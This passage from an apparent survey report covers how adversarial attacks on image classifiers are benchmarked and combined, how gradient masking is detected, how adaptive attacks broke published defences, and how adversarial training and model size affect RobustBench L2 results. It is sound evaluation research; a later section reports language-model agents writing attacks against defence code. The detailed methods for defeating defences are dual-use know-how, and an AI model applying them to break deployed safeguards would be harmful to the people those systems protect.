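| BIM | ART | 22.6 | 95.7% | 1,590 |

The top five attacks are too close for their order to mean much, and they have different weaknesses. DDN and APGD tie on average, but DDN did better on a network with certified training (88.7 against 81.1) and APGD did better on one that obscures its gradients (92.8 against 83.2). ALMA's results varied more. It had the highest score on one model and shared the highest on another, but it did so badly on two others that its average is only 76.

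Cinà and colleagues looked for features that the best attacks share across all norms. Nearly all of these attacks normalise the gradient, and none uses a fixed step size. Momentum and the Adam optimiser appear only occasionally. Because the attacks differ in many ways at once, this pattern doesn't prove that any one feature causes the high scores.

Carlini and Wagner's attack falls in the middle of the field and appears at neither end of the table. Its scores in the appendix average 82 for AdvLib, 79 for Foolbox, 78 for CleverHans, 69 for ART and 65 for TorchAttacks.

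The query cap puts this attack at a particular disadvantage. Most implementations allow 10,000 iterations for each value of c by default, but 2,000 queries allow only 1,000 iterations in total, or about 110 for each of nine values. ART's version gets even fewer because it computes the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per iteration. In the ALMA paper's tests, where the attack used about 16,000 queries, it did slightly better than DDN on CIFAR-10. Its AttackBench score is therefore a fair measure of how well it performs with 2,000 queries, but not of how well it can perform with more.

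### One attack, several programs

Different implementations of the same attack can vary in strength. This table compares the highest and lowest L2 scores on CIFAR-10 for different implementations of five attacks, mostly calculated from the appendix.

| Attack | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 92.9 (original) | 71.5 (ART) |
| FMN | 90.8 (AdvLib) | 53.9 (Foolbox) |
| BIM | 88.3 (Foolbox) | 22.6 (ART) |
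| PGD | 83.0 (TorchAttacks) | 54.7 (AdvLib) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 81.8 (AdvLib) | 64.8 (TorchAttacks) |

No library is best throughout. AdvLib has the strongest FMN and the weakest PGD.

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low APGD scores to its default of five random starts, compared with one in the original code. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they use up the queries at the first few L2 limits, leaving too few to test smaller ones.

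APGD's L2 scores on ImageNet are even further apart, at 95.9 in AdvLib and 36.2 in the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. This difference may not explain the whole 60-point gap. On CIFAR-10, the original scored slightly higher than AdvLib (92.9 against 90.8), and on an L2-trained ImageNet model, Croce and Hein got robust accuracies only 0.6 points apart with the two losses. Running the original code with DLR would show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

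The table omits TorchAttacks' version of APGD because it never ran an attack. It made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. The 5.2% of images it was counted as fooling on the undefended network were those the network already got wrong. By the formula it should score 0, but the appendix lists 66.2. The published scores may therefore be much too high for any version that often fails, including Carlini and Wagner's attack in ART and TorchAttacks, which failed on 39% and 27% of images respectively on one adversarially trained network. The leading attacks fooled at least 99% of images, so the problem should hardly affect them.

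Before trusting an attack's result, an evaluator should check which loss the attack used, how many times it started, and how many queries it made. A query count of one forward pass is an obvious warning sign.

### Why a combination is stronger

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so for every attack there were images on which another one found a smaller perturbation. Since no attack can return a distance below the true minimum, the smallest distance over several attacks is at least as accurate as any single attack's result.

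Suppose attack A finds distances of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 on three images, and attack B finds 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean distance is 0.57 for A and 0.5 for B, but taking the smaller distance for each image lowers it to 0.4. The gain comes from the two images on which the attacks find different distances. Adding a weaker attack can therefore help if it fails on different images from the others, even when adding a stronger attack that fails on the same images would gain nothing.

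### AutoAttack's four members

AutoAttack applies this idea at a single limit. Its four attacks run in the order below, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool.

| Member | Runs | Queries per surviving image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | about 2,800 |
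| Square Attack | 1 run | 5,000 |

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation by repeatedly treating the decision boundary as flat, much as DeepFool does. Its untargeted form needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted form considers only the boundary between the true class and one other class.

AutoAttack needs far more queries on robust models than on weak ones. Scionis and colleagues measured its average number of queries per image on 30 models. Under L2, their figures closely fit a total of about 200 queries for every image, plus about 9,600 for each image on which all four attacks fail. A model with a robust accuracy of 73.4% took 7,217 queries per image, while one with a robust accuracy of zero took 195. The table's figure for FAB is the total minus the figures for the other three attacks.

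In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests of six L2-trained models, AutoAttack found robust accuracies 0.1 to 6.8 points lower than the models' developers had reported. Targeted APGD alone gave the same result as AutoAttack on all six. FAB and Square Attack lowered none of the scores further, though they account for about four fifths of the computation spent on an image that survives every attack.

Those two attacks are included in case APGD fails on a model. One CIFAR-10 defence makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients give little guidance. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.031, targeted APGD left it with 32.3% robust accuracy, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack lowered the figure to 20.4%, and all four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%. Square Attack will probably add nothing on an ordinary L2-trained model, but an evaluator can't be sure in advance.

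### Choosing attacks by what they add

AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks with fixed settings and gives only one point on the robustness curve. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed choosing a combination of minimum-distance attacks to suit a given number of queries.

They first adapted APGD to search for the smallest perturbation in a single run, since the standard version has to run again for each size limit. The new version adjusts its radius at every iteration, much as FMN does, and changes the step size in proportion to the radius. As in ordinary APGD, checkpoints can halve the step size, but the attack then restarts from its best adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss.

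For L2, the candidates were this attack with each of two losses, ALMA, DDN, FMN, PDGD and a variant of PDGD. Each had an ordinary run and nine targeted runs, and all except ALMA and DDN also had five random restarts. That makes 95 runs of up to 1,000 queries each, or up to 95,000 queries per image, so Scionis and colleagues ran them all only on a set of reference models and recorded the smallest distance after every ten queries.

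A greedy algorithm then uses these records to divide a smaller budget. It starts with no attacks. At each step it evaluates giving any one run more queries, in multiples of 100 up to 1,000, and picks the change with the largest gain in average optimality score per added query. Suppose the current combination scores 97.0%. Another 400 queries for ALMA would raise that to 97.8%, and 100 for FMN would raise it to 97.3%. FMN gains 0.3 points per hundred queries and ALMA gains 0.2, so the algorithm chooses FMN.

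The algorithm never takes queries back, so each larger combination contains the smaller ones, and an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and extend the same run later. The drawback is that it can miss two changes that help only when made together. For L2 it produced these allocations:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
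| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Minimum-distance APGD, DLR | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Minimum-distance APGD, cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |

DDN tied for first in AttackBench's L2 results on CIFAR-10 but gets no queries, while ALMA, which averaged 76, gets at least 1,000. DDN presumably finds little that the other attacks miss. The two studies also used different models, so the one that allocated queries may have included fewer on which ALMA fails.

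### How the combinations compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. At the usual L2 limits, even the 4,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13. The table gives averages over these models, and some of the averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

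| Attack | Optimality score | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.1 | – |
| 4,000 queries | 98.8 | 1.0 points lower |
| 8,000 queries | 99.4 | 1.4 points lower |
| 12,000 queries | 99.6 | 1.5 points lower |

Most of the gain came from the first 4,000 queries. At 12,000 queries, robust accuracy was 0.7 points lower than under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 models and 2.9 points lower on the ImageNet models. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was still stronger, by 0.2 points on average.

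Of the 13 test models, 12 had been trained against L-infinity perturbations and one against changes to a limited number of pixels, so none had been trained against L2 perturbations. Four of the 17 models used to choose the allocations had been trained specifically against L2. The 12,000-query combination matched AutoAttack's robust accuracy on three of these and was 0.1 points weaker on the fourth. The advantage over AutoAttack therefore seems to apply mainly to models tested under a norm they weren't trained to resist.

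Whether the combinations use fewer queries than AutoAttack depends on the model. On seven of the eight CIFAR-10 test models, AutoAttack used between 5,900 and 7,000 queries per image, so the 4,000-query combination did better with fewer queries. On the five ImageNet models, where the gains were largest, AutoAttack used between 372 and 3,231 queries per image, which is fewer than the combinations used. However, the combinations also produced a whole robustness curve rather than the single point AutoAttack gives.

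Comparing whole curves is less reliable than comparing results at the customary limits, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten limits for each model and joined the results with straight lines. For example, if robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 0.4, 35% at 0.6 and 20% at 0.8, but the test skips 0.6, the line gives 40% there and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Where the curve bends the other way, the line makes it look stronger.

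The optimality scores also depend on which attacks define the best-known curve, which here comes only from the candidate pool and so excludes FAB and Square Attack. A score of 99.6% shows that 12,000 queries recover nearly everything the 95 runs would have found, but it doesn't account for adversarial examples that all 95 missed.

Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't properly test models whose gradients are hidden or not useful. For these models, the evaluator should add Square Attack or a label-only attack.

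## Detecting an attack that has failed

A few quick checks can often reveal whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack was weak. Failing any of them is good evidence that the measured robust accuracy is too high, but an attack can pass them all and still be too weak.

### How a model hides its gradients

Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist close to the image but the gradient gives no useful direction towards them. One cause is a step in the classifier's computation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. The two-pixel linear classifier from earlier sections has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.4, which is 2.5 at the image (0.9, 0.8), and the boundary is 0.5 away. If the classifier rounds its score to two decimal places, the boundary moves by at most 0.001, so the classifier is no more robust. But a tiny change to either pixel leaves the rounded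 score at 2.5, so the gradient is zero at this image and almost everywhere else.

PGD has no direction to follow, so it stays where it is. An attack that tries larger changes can still find a direction. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 changes the score from 2.5 to 2.8, and raising the second by 0.1 instead changes it to 2.9. The slopes are therefore 3 and 4, which are the original weights.

Saturated outputs, such as those of defensively distilled networks, can cause attacks that use cross-entropy to fail. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that a distilled network had 99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR.

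A gradient can also be non-zero but accurate only over a tiny distance. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A very small change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the logits jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) plotted the defended model's loss along a random direction. The loss stayed roughly constant, jumped and levelled off again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the jumps.

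### The checks, in order

The table starts with checks that need no attack. The names in brackets are Pintor and colleagues' six indicators, which a program can compute. Most of the other checks come from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient on ten images (unavailable gradients) | No errors and no zero gradients | Rounding, saturation or another step without a useful derivative |
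| Compare the loss at an image with the loss very close to it (unstable predictions) | Almost equal | A random model or a jagged loss |
| Run the attack and plot the highest loss so far (incomplete optimisation) | Rises, then levels off | Too few steps if it is still rising; a misleading gradient if it never rises |
| Look for wrong labels along the path (silent success) | The program returns any adversarial example it finds | The program returns only its last image |
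| Double the number of steps | Robust accuracy hardly changes | The first run was too short |
| Compare with a single step of length ε | Many steps do at least as well | A masked gradient or a bad step size |
| Raise ε as far as it will go (unconstrained attack failure) | Robust accuracy falls to 0 | The attack is stuck in a flat region or a local maximum |
| Compare with random noise and gradient-free attacks, image by image | The gradient attack wins almost everywhere | A masked gradient or poor settings |
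| If the attack used a simplified copy of the model, test the real one (transfer failure) | The same images fool both | The copy leaves out an important part of the defence |

For the stability check, Pintor and colleagues draw 100 points from an L2 ball of radius 0.001 around the image and average the relative change in the loss. They flag the loss as unstable if this average is 10% or more. They consider an attack unfinished if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. For example, if the highest loss so far goes from 0.4 at the start to 2.0 ten steps before the end and 2.1 at the end, the last ten steps account for 0.1 of the total improvement of 1.7, or about 6%, so the attack should run for longer.

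If the step size and starting point stay the same and the program keeps every success, doubling the number of steps should never make an attack succeed less often, because the longer run contains the shorter one. APGD can be an exception, because its schedule depends on the total number of steps. A program that returns only the last image can lose many successes. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, this error discarded adversarial examples for 23% of the images.

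The test with a growing ε has exact end points under L2. Two images with d pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √d apart, so at a limit of 55.4 on CIFAR-10 the attacker can use any image. Robust accuracy must then be 0 unless the model gives every image the same label. Half that limit is enough for a strict test, because a uniform mid-grey image lies within 27.7 of every CIFAR-10 image and the model can give it only one label. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at 27.7 is at most 10%. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the distance to mid-grey is at most 194.

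A defence based on error-correcting codes failed the L-infinity version of this test. The paper proposing it reported almost 40% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image grey, and cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to an unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials. After removing it and strengthening the attack, they cut accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

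Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. Random noise should rarely beat a gradient attack, but on one MNIST defence a few thousand random tries reduced accuracy to below 50%. Tramèr and colleagues found that this defence mislabelled even unchanged images on 5% to 10% of passes, so the repeated tries succeeded mostly because of the model's randomness.

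### How reliable are the alarms?

Pintor and colleagues applied their indicators to seven published defences, using L-infinity limits and 100 images for each. At least one indicator fired on every defence. The corresponding fixes to the attacks lowered robust accuracies from 32–95% to 0–9%. No indicator fired on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, both of which PGD had attacked properly.

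The unconstrained-attack indicator may, however, give false alarms. It fired on all five models that Pintor and colleagues took from RobustBench, because APGD without a limit failed on two to five of ten images. They concluded that these evaluations were unreliable, yet the best known robust accuracies on RobustBench for the corresponding entries are still within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. An attack can get stuck far from the original image even if it works well within the usual limit, so this alarm justifies trying other losses but not rejecting the score.

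AutoAttack now prints warnings when it encounters problems such as randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench also flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable if Square Attack gets a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues object that Square Attack has a harder search problem and can miss the same adversarial examples as the gradient-based attacks, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the evaluation is reliable.

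One flagged model adds a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations was 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original network. Also testing it on adversarial examples transferred from the original network lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, which erased the apparent improvement of almost five points. This test takes little compute when a defence modifies a model that is still available.

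Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every item, and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not pass them all. The checks are most useful for choosing what to fix before the next attack.

### Building an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and showed that all of them were substantially less robust than claimed. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but many had reused one designed for an older defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the papers and stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent.

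The evaluator reads the code to find which parts determine the label, then writes the whole defence as one function from image to scores, because an attack on the classifier alone may fail once the rest of the defence processes the image. If a step has no useful derivative, the evaluator keeps it on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

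Suppose a defence applies a function h, such as rounding or compression, before a classifier f. If h changes the image only slightly, the identity function is a natural stand-in, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x f(h(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=h(x)}.$$

The classifier still receives the processed image, but the backward pass treats the processing step as if it had changed nothing. In the two-pixel example, the rounding comes after the score. Giving the rounding a derivative of 1 restores the gradient (3, 4), and PGD can reach the boundary as before.

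The stand-in has to at least roughly resemble the step it replaces, and it doesn't deal with randomness. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. With the identity function as the stand-in, PGD reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 35% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15%.

Improving the attack's loss must also bring the image closer to fooling the defence. One defence used a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the predicted class's detector gave it a low score. The original attack first made the classifier mislabel the image, then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if that score belonged to a class other than the predicted one. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one target class, made the classifier predict it, then raised that class's detector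 score. Repeating this for every wrong class reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

A second version of the same defence kept 37% accuracy, down from 55%. Tramèr and colleagues thought accuracy was unlikely to fall much further, because the defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so it was reasonable to stop there.

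### Two of the thirteen defences

Both of these tests used CIFAR-10 and L-infinity limits. The original paper claimed 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for k-Winners-Take-All combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step. Averaging over such a wide region smooths out the jumps in the loss and reveals its general slope.

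After 100 of these steps, accuracy was 0.16%. The attack needed two million gradients per image, whereas AutoAttack stops after about 10,000 queries. Adversarial training without this defence would have done far better, so the defence had made the network less robust. AutoAttack left a different network with the same defence at 18.5% accuracy. RobustBench lists 7.40% for that network after one more restart of APGD and 30 of Square Attack.

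The other defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool them all. Its paper claimed 48.4% at a limit of 0.01. Nothing in the design suggested gradient masking, but the original PGD attack had used only ten steps of ε/10, which reach the limit only if every step goes the same way. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

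| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack added | 5% |
| Boundary-following attack repeated | 0% |

The original results contained two warning signs. At a limit of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%), which would have been surprising for a defense that only adds a loss term to ordinary training. PGD was also less effective than the same attack without a random start. Three of the original attacks were almost identical, so their agreement added little evidence.

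Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve groups confirmed that the new results were accurate, and the thirteenth did not respond. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the original evaluations had not shown the underlying ideas to work, not that the ideas are worthless.

### The MeanSparse models on RobustBench

Weak evaluations can still affect the top of a leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after adversarial training by adding an operator before each activation function. The operator blocks small variations around each channel's average value, so a feature close to the average no longer responds to small changes in the image. The operator's derivative is zero in that range, but a larger change can still push the feature out of it.

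AutoAttack doesn't replace this derivative with an approximation, so RobustBench also lists results from both versions of APGD with BPDA, which does. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Original network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
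| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to make the two networks 1.6 and 1.0 points more robust, but with the stand-in, the modified networks were 0.6 and 2.1 points less robust than the originals. RobustBench's reliability flag is off for both modified networks, which supports Pintor and colleagues' objection to relying on Square Attack. The AutoAttack figures were only 2 to 3 points too high, but gains near the top of the ranking are often no larger.

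### Multi-resolution ensembles and purification

A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of a network. For each class, its CrossMax rule adjusts the layers' scores and outputs the third highest. The defence had done well against AutoAttack. It also seemed to have meaningful gradients, because an unlimited attack on a blank image produced recognisable features of the target class.

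In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found two signs of gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, many of which disappeared when the researchers fixed the random choices. When they ran Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which guarantees that an adversarial example exists near each image, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

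The main improvement to the attack was to build perturbations on a copy of the model that averaged the layers instead of using CrossMax, then test them on the real model. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. From the third row on, each attack includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
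| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations built on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation. The attack measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output, so the total could be ten times the allowed size. The table comes from the corrected version, in which the defence still loses most of its claimed robustness. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved the adversarial images and checked them against the originals with a separate program. Without such a check, a faulty attack can make a model look less robust than it is.

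Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before classification. Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that adaptive attacks should struggle against *DDAD*, their defence that detects suspicious batches and denoises them. For two classes, the error rate on adversarial images is at most the clean error rate plus the L1 divergence (between 0 and 2) of clean and adversarial images. An attacker who evades the detector by making adversarial images statistically similar to clean ones therefore also lowers this limit on the error rate.

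The argument has two weaknesses. Its limit on the error rate is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1, because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The detector also measures a different statistic from the L1 divergence, and an attacker might keep that statistic small while the divergence stays large. DDAD's developers report better results than earlier defences under adaptive white-box attacks. An independent test should send gradients through the denoiser and attack both routes through the defence, because the detector's yes-or-no decision has no useful derivative.

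### Attacks written by language models

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could test every defence, because someone can always design a defence that blocks a given attack. Language-model agents may partly get around this by reading a defence's code and writing a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Each agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images to attack under an L-infinity limit. A defence counted as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy.

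The agents worked in four steps: run the model, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend that step to PGD. On the real code, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 defences respectively. Most failures at the second step involved operations without a simple derivative. In one case the agent wrote a stand-in that returned the sum of the input pixels as the gradient. The gradient was nonzero, so it would have passed the first check in the table above, but it gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD failed because of misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

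By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, respectively. These figures are well over a year old, and language models have since become much better at programming, so current agents would probably break more.

It is easy to verify that an agent has broken a defence, but as with any other attack, its failure to do so is weak evidence that the defence is robust. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough to add to an ordinary evaluation.

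## How results depend on the model

When the attack is the same, differences in robust accuracy come from the models. Croce and colleagues include one ordinary classifier as a baseline in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 tables. It correctly labels 94.78% of unchanged images, but 0.00% after AutoAttack perturbs them within an L2 limit of 0.5. This is expected because the DDN attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a median L2 distance of about 0.13, roughly a quarter of that limit.

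The baseline is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width. The best L2 entry with the same architecture has 83.68% robust accuracy, and nearly all of the difference between it and the baseline comes from how its developers trained it.

### Adversarial training

The main way to make a network robust is adversarial training. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the network in its current state, usually with about ten steps of PGD. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, using their correct labels. In a formula, with θ for the weights and L for the loss, it looks for

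$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Adversarial training with a 10-step attack computes 10 extra gradients per weight update, so it takes about 11 times as long as ordinary training. For this reason, training often uses a weaker attack than the final test. Kang and colleagues, for example, used 10 steps in training and 50 in testing.

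The two-pixel linear classifier shows why adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data. Its score at (0.9, 0.8) is 2.5, and the boundary is 0.5 away. Ordinary training can reduce the loss on this image by doubling w and b. The score rises to 5 and cross-entropy falls from 0.08 to 0.007, but the boundary stays where it was. Under adversarial training with a limit of 0.6, the worst perturbation lowers the original score by 0.6 × 5 = 3, to −0.5. Doubling w and b would now lower that score to −1 and raise the loss from 0.97 to 1.31. To reduce the loss, training has to move the boundary. For example, raising b from −3.4 to −2.4 increases the distance from 0.5 to 0.7.

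That change also moves the boundary closer to images of the other class, so the worst-case perturbations of those images raise the loss. A deep network can bend its boundary more flexibly, but the same conflict arises wherever two classes are close together.

### The L2 leaderboard

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for L2 has 20 robust models, with robust accuracies from 66.09% to 84.97%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, dates them all between 2019 and 2024, so the table had gained nothing from 2025 or the first half of 2026. These are some of the entries:

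| Year | Network | Images beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-28-4 | none | 88.02% | 66.09% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 89.05% | 66.44% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | generated | 92.41% | 80.42% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 94.74% | 80.53% |
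| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | generated | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | generated | 95.54% | 84.97% |

Second place, at 84.33%, goes to a MeanSparse network, the kind whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated under L-infinity.

Models further down this list tend to have both higher robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy, so the more robust models usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary images too. Even so, Bunzel found that the 20 models' clean accuracy averaged 7.7 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. For the nine models with a published ordinary version of exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 4.0 points.

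One L2 model seems to be 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The gap matches the one between the 95.74% network in the table and the smaller ordinary network, at 95.34%, that Bunzel had to use for comparison. The robust model had also trained on extra images, so the gap is hardly evidence that robustness comes without a loss of accuracy.

### Size, data and training method

The leaderboard mixes the effects of bigger networks, more data and better training methods, but some pairs of results differ mainly in one of these. Useful pairs come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020), *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Where the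 leaderboard differs slightly from Wang and colleagues' tables, this report uses their tables for comparisons with their networks.

| What changes | What stays the same | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 | Rebuffi's method, generated images | 75.86% to 78.80% | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | Rebuffi's method, generated images | 78.80% to 80.42% | 1.6 |
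| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | Wang's method, 1 million generated images | 79.98% to 81.16% | 1.2 |
| No extra images to real ones | Gowal's WideResNet-70-16 | 74.50% to 80.53% | 6.0 |
| Generated images to real ones | Rebuffi's WideResNet-70-16 | 80.42% to 82.32% | 1.9 |
| Older image generator to newer | WideResNet-28-10, 1 million images | 78.69% to 79.98% | 1.3 |
| 1 million generated images to 50 million | Wang's WideResNet-28-10 | 79.98% to 83.63% | 3.7 |
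| 1 million generated images to 50 million | Wang's WideResNet-70-16 | 81.16% to 84.86% | 3.7 |

Training data made the largest difference. Going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a 70-16 raised the number of weights from 36 million to 267 million and added 1.2 to 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues' smaller network, trained on plenty of generated images, beat Gowal and colleagues' large one, trained without extra images, by 9 points.

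The generated images come from a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by removing noise step by step. Wang and colleagues' diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so the method needs no outside data. The generated images probably help so much because adversarial training easily memorises a small training set, after which robustness on new images gets worse. In the 50-million run on the large network, four fifths of the images shown during training were generated. The network was trained on each generated image fewer than twice on average, but on each original about 400 times. In a shorter run with one million generated images, it was trained on each generated image 14 times.

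The last two rows of the table slightly overstate the effect of the number of images, because the 50-million-image runs also trained for four or five times as many epochs (an epoch here is 50,000 training images). In Wang and colleagues' L-infinity tests, doubling both the epochs and the batch size with one million images added only 0.6 points. Moving to 50 million images and doubling both again added another 3.2 points. Most of the L2 gain therefore probably comes from having more varied images.

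The effect of the training method is harder to isolate. On a PreActResNet-18 with generated images, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper-based adversarial training reached 76.15%, against 75.86% for Rebuffi and colleagues' method. This 0.3-point difference is small enough to be chance. The better generator also helped less on the larger network, adding 0.7 points instead of 1.3, but these figures come from comparing two papers whose training details differ in other ways.

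### Vision transformers

All the leading L2 entries are WideResNets. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*) instead trained vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and learn how each patch relates to the others. They trained them on Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images.

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
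|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 95.54% | 84.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 96.53% | 85.40% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 96.73% | 85.86% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 96.82% | 85.67% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 6,000 | 97.00% | 86.06% |

The highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this limit still appears to be 86.06%. The smaller transformer has a third of the WideResNet's weights, but with equal training its robust accuracy was 0.5 points higher. When Wang and colleagues trained one L-infinity model five times, its robust accuracy varied by only 0.12 points, so the 0.5-point difference is probably not just chance.

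The transformers' advantage comes from their higher clean accuracy. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 10.9 points for the best transformer and 10.7 points for the WideResNet, so the transformer stayed ahead only because it started 1.5 points higher.

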